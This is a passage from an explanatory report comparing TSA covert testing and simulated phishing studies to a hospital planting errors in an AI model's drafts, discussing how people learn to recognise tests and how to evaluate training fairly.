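Officers also learn to recognise the tests. The TSA's page *Covert Testing* says that when officers begin to detect a method consistently, the testers devise harder ones. A hospital would likewise have to keep changing its planted errors, because otherwise a rising detection rate might only mean that clinicians had learned what a planted error looks like.

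### Simulated phishing emails

Hunter and colleagues compare drills to simulated phishing, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails and counts how many click. Many companies show training material to employees who click. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) point out in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* that recent field studies have produced conflicting results on whether this makes employees less likely to fall for the next scam.

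*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) covers more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations, who received over 13,000 simulated emails over 12 months. It reports that continuous training halved the rate of successful attacks within six months. But large randomised comparisons have found only a small benefit from training, or no statistically significant benefit.

Differences between emails make such trends hard to interpret. Only 1 or 2 percent of employees may click on a dull email, while 30 percent may click on a more tempting one. If a company sends emails that are easier to spot later in the year, its click rate will fall even if no one has learned anything. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-term study at a large company, tried to balance this by randomising the order of the emails for each participant.

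That study also shows how people can learn to recognize planted items. The company put warnings on the simulated emails but not on suspicious ones that its filter had let through. An employee who fell for one simulated email might therefore have learned to treat the warning as evidence of an exercise. If a hospital's drills always ended with a blocked "sign" button, clinicians could start signing first and checking only when the button failed.

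Repeated failures are also ambiguous. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) explains that someone who keeps clicking may have always been vulnerable, or their behaviour may have changed in response to earlier tests. Companies also train people who have already failed, so trained employees can look worse than untrained ones even if the training works.

The same would happen to a hospital that sent every clinician who failed a drill to a training course and then compared them with everyone else. To test the course, the hospital would need to choose at random which of those clinicians take it first, and then give both groups planted errors of equal difficulty. Even a clear improvement would show only that clinicians had become better at catching planted errors. The hospital would still have to audit ordinary drafts to learn whether clinicians also caught more of the assistant's own mistakes.
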